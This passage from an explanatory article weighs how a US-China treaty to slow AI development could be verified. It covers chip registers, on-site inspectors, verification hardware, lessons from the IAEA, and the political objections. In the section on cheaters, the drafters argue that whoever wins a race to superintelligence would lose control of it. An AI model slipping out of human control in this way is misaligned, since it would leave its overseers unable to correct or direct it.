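The political limit is that a state must be willing to risk misuse of the knowledge or chips it shares. Weapons receive the worst rating because they move around and armies will not let a rival examine them closely. So the promise on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen is close to the kind of agreement these researchers consider hardest to verify.

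The most important change is for data centres, from "no" to "yes". It depends on two things that do not yet exist at the necessary scale: simple verification hardware inside the data centres, and a shared data centre, much like the trusted cluster described earlier, that both sides have checked. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital activity is harder to verify than physical activity, and point out that computers already use cryptography to check one another's identity on the internet. That example is better evidence that the mathematics is sound than that the method would work under a treaty, because a bank and its customer both want their connection to be secure, whereas a state breaking a treaty would be attacking the equipment in its own building.

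If both governments began serious work in January 2027, the five years would end in early 2032. Research and state policy could shorten the wait for some agreements, and Harack and colleagues urge governments to start this work before deciding which agreements to sign. If small data centres matter too, as Harack and colleagues assume, verification hardware might have to be installed in thousands of buildings.

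### Inspectors first, technology later

Scher and Thiergart give the most optimistic starting date, because their first step needs no new technology. Countries would declare their AI data centres, and inspectors would visit them, check a random sample of the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register of who owns each chip and where it is could be ready in less than a year. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work still says that inspections could begin almost immediately.

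Chips that securely report their own location would not be ready for at least two years. The two governments could not rely on tests of finished models either because, according to MIRI, models are improving faster than the methods for testing them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can stand in for missing technology. This works best for counting and locating chips. Cameras and guards can establish that a chip has not left a building, even if the chip has no mechanism for proving its location. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments badly want an agreement, with political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors can start this year only if fear of AI has already made each state willing to grant more access.

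They also suggest that verification should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long. By this standard, for a run that would normally use 100,000 H100s, a chip register could miss 1,000 H100s in one hidden cluster and still do its job, but it would fail if it missed 10,000.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

People who propose an international inspectorate for AI usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "vital role model" and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. The MIRI draft points out that intelligence from member states helped the agency in both cases.

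Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked past the institution to 24 tools that its inspectors and analysts use. She discusses three in detail and rates how feasible an AI version of each would be:

- A database of public information is highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
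- Voluntary reports have medium feasibility. States can tell the IAEA about trade or materials that they have no duty to declare, and AI companies already publish some information about their models. They could add incidents, cases of misuse and the results of safety tests.
- A complete inventory has low feasibility. Nuclear plants must list all their material by type, quantity and place. A data centre could list its chips and other hardware in the same way, but no organisation has the authority to demand the list.

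These ratings measure how easily somebody could start, not how much a rival would learn. The inventory would be far more useful to American or Chinese inspectors than the database. Krawec rates the inventory low because no organisation can compel companies to report, but a treaty would change that. The registers in the MIRI draft are inventories of this kind.

An AI agreement could also adopt the IAEA's procedure for handling discrepancies. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency first asks the state for an explanation. It may then repeat its measurements, sometimes while the plant stops a production line for a recount, and it can ask for a special inspection with wider access. A data centre could stop a group of chips for a recount within minutes, though customers would notice the interruption.

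Measurement is the main part of nuclear verification that does not carry over to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the IAEA's strength depends on physical evidence, such as countable centrifuges and detectable traces of nuclear material, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Chips can fill part of this gap, since inspectors can count them too. But a chip that was used to train a forbidden model looks like any other chip, whereas inspectors can wipe a table and find traces of enriched uranium that somebody once handled in the room.

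The IAEA is also a poor precedent for two great powers. It inspects mainly to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The United States and China are both recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they let the agency inspect only civilian sites they have offered. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) adds that the IAEA cannot punish violations itself and has to refer them to the UN Security Council, where Washington and Beijing each have a veto. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear verification took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

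### Who wants to slow down

The heads of some AI companies now support slower AI development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

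Evaluators inside the companies would somewhat resemble the resident inspectors in the MIRI draft, and could work out which records an outsider needs to see. But they would give China little assurance, because American companies would have admitted them under American law. To be assured, China would have to help choose the evaluators or have its own way to check their findings.

Neither government has taken up these proposals. Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Xi's calls for safety and human control would not require China to slow down, and James Lewis believes Beijing sees no need to. If Chris McGuire is right, the dialogue and incident channel may be near the limit of what the two countries will accept.

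Scher and his colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose working towards the treaty in stages. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration that might, for example, rule out first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Their governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give advance notice of very large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel fits among the early measures, but the two governments have announced neither the reports nor the notice of training runs. Advance notice would be a useful test of intentions, because it limits nothing and the other side could compare it with satellite images of the largest sites.

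### Spies, cheaters and a council of two

Even governments that wanted to slow AI development might object to giving inspectors access. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and the owner could supervise them and log everything they looked at. But they could still remember a training method that would be valuable to the owner's rivals. The drafters admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would expose much less, but it isn't ready. Washington would therefore have to choose between an early agreement that exposes American methods to Chinese inspectors and a later one that protects those methods better.

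For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners. No army would sign without an exception like this, but it would also make these sites the best place to hide a forbidden training run. The drafters add that unequal rules could make the treaty look unfair.

A government might also fear that its rival would cheat and win. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a secret Chinese project could gain a lot while American companies stood still. They mainly reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because the winner would lose control of it too. That argument persuades only people who already fear losing control, and a government that didn't would see an opportunity. The low compute limit is a better reply, because a cheater would have to break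 the rules on a large scale or for a long time before gaining anything.

The last objection is that the agreement would give two governments power over what research the rest of the world may do. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and could face attack if they tried to build superintelligence. Officials would track researchers, possibly for decades. The drafters answer that superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also say that narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse, though they leave most of the details to later negotiations. Their comparison is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the world would accept the surveillance without any benefit.

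The problem would arise first in Taiwan, where inspectors would have to monitor chip factories and China, which claims the island, would help direct them. The drafters note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the AI inspectors would answer to a council on which China held one of two seats, while the IAEA answers to a board of many countries.
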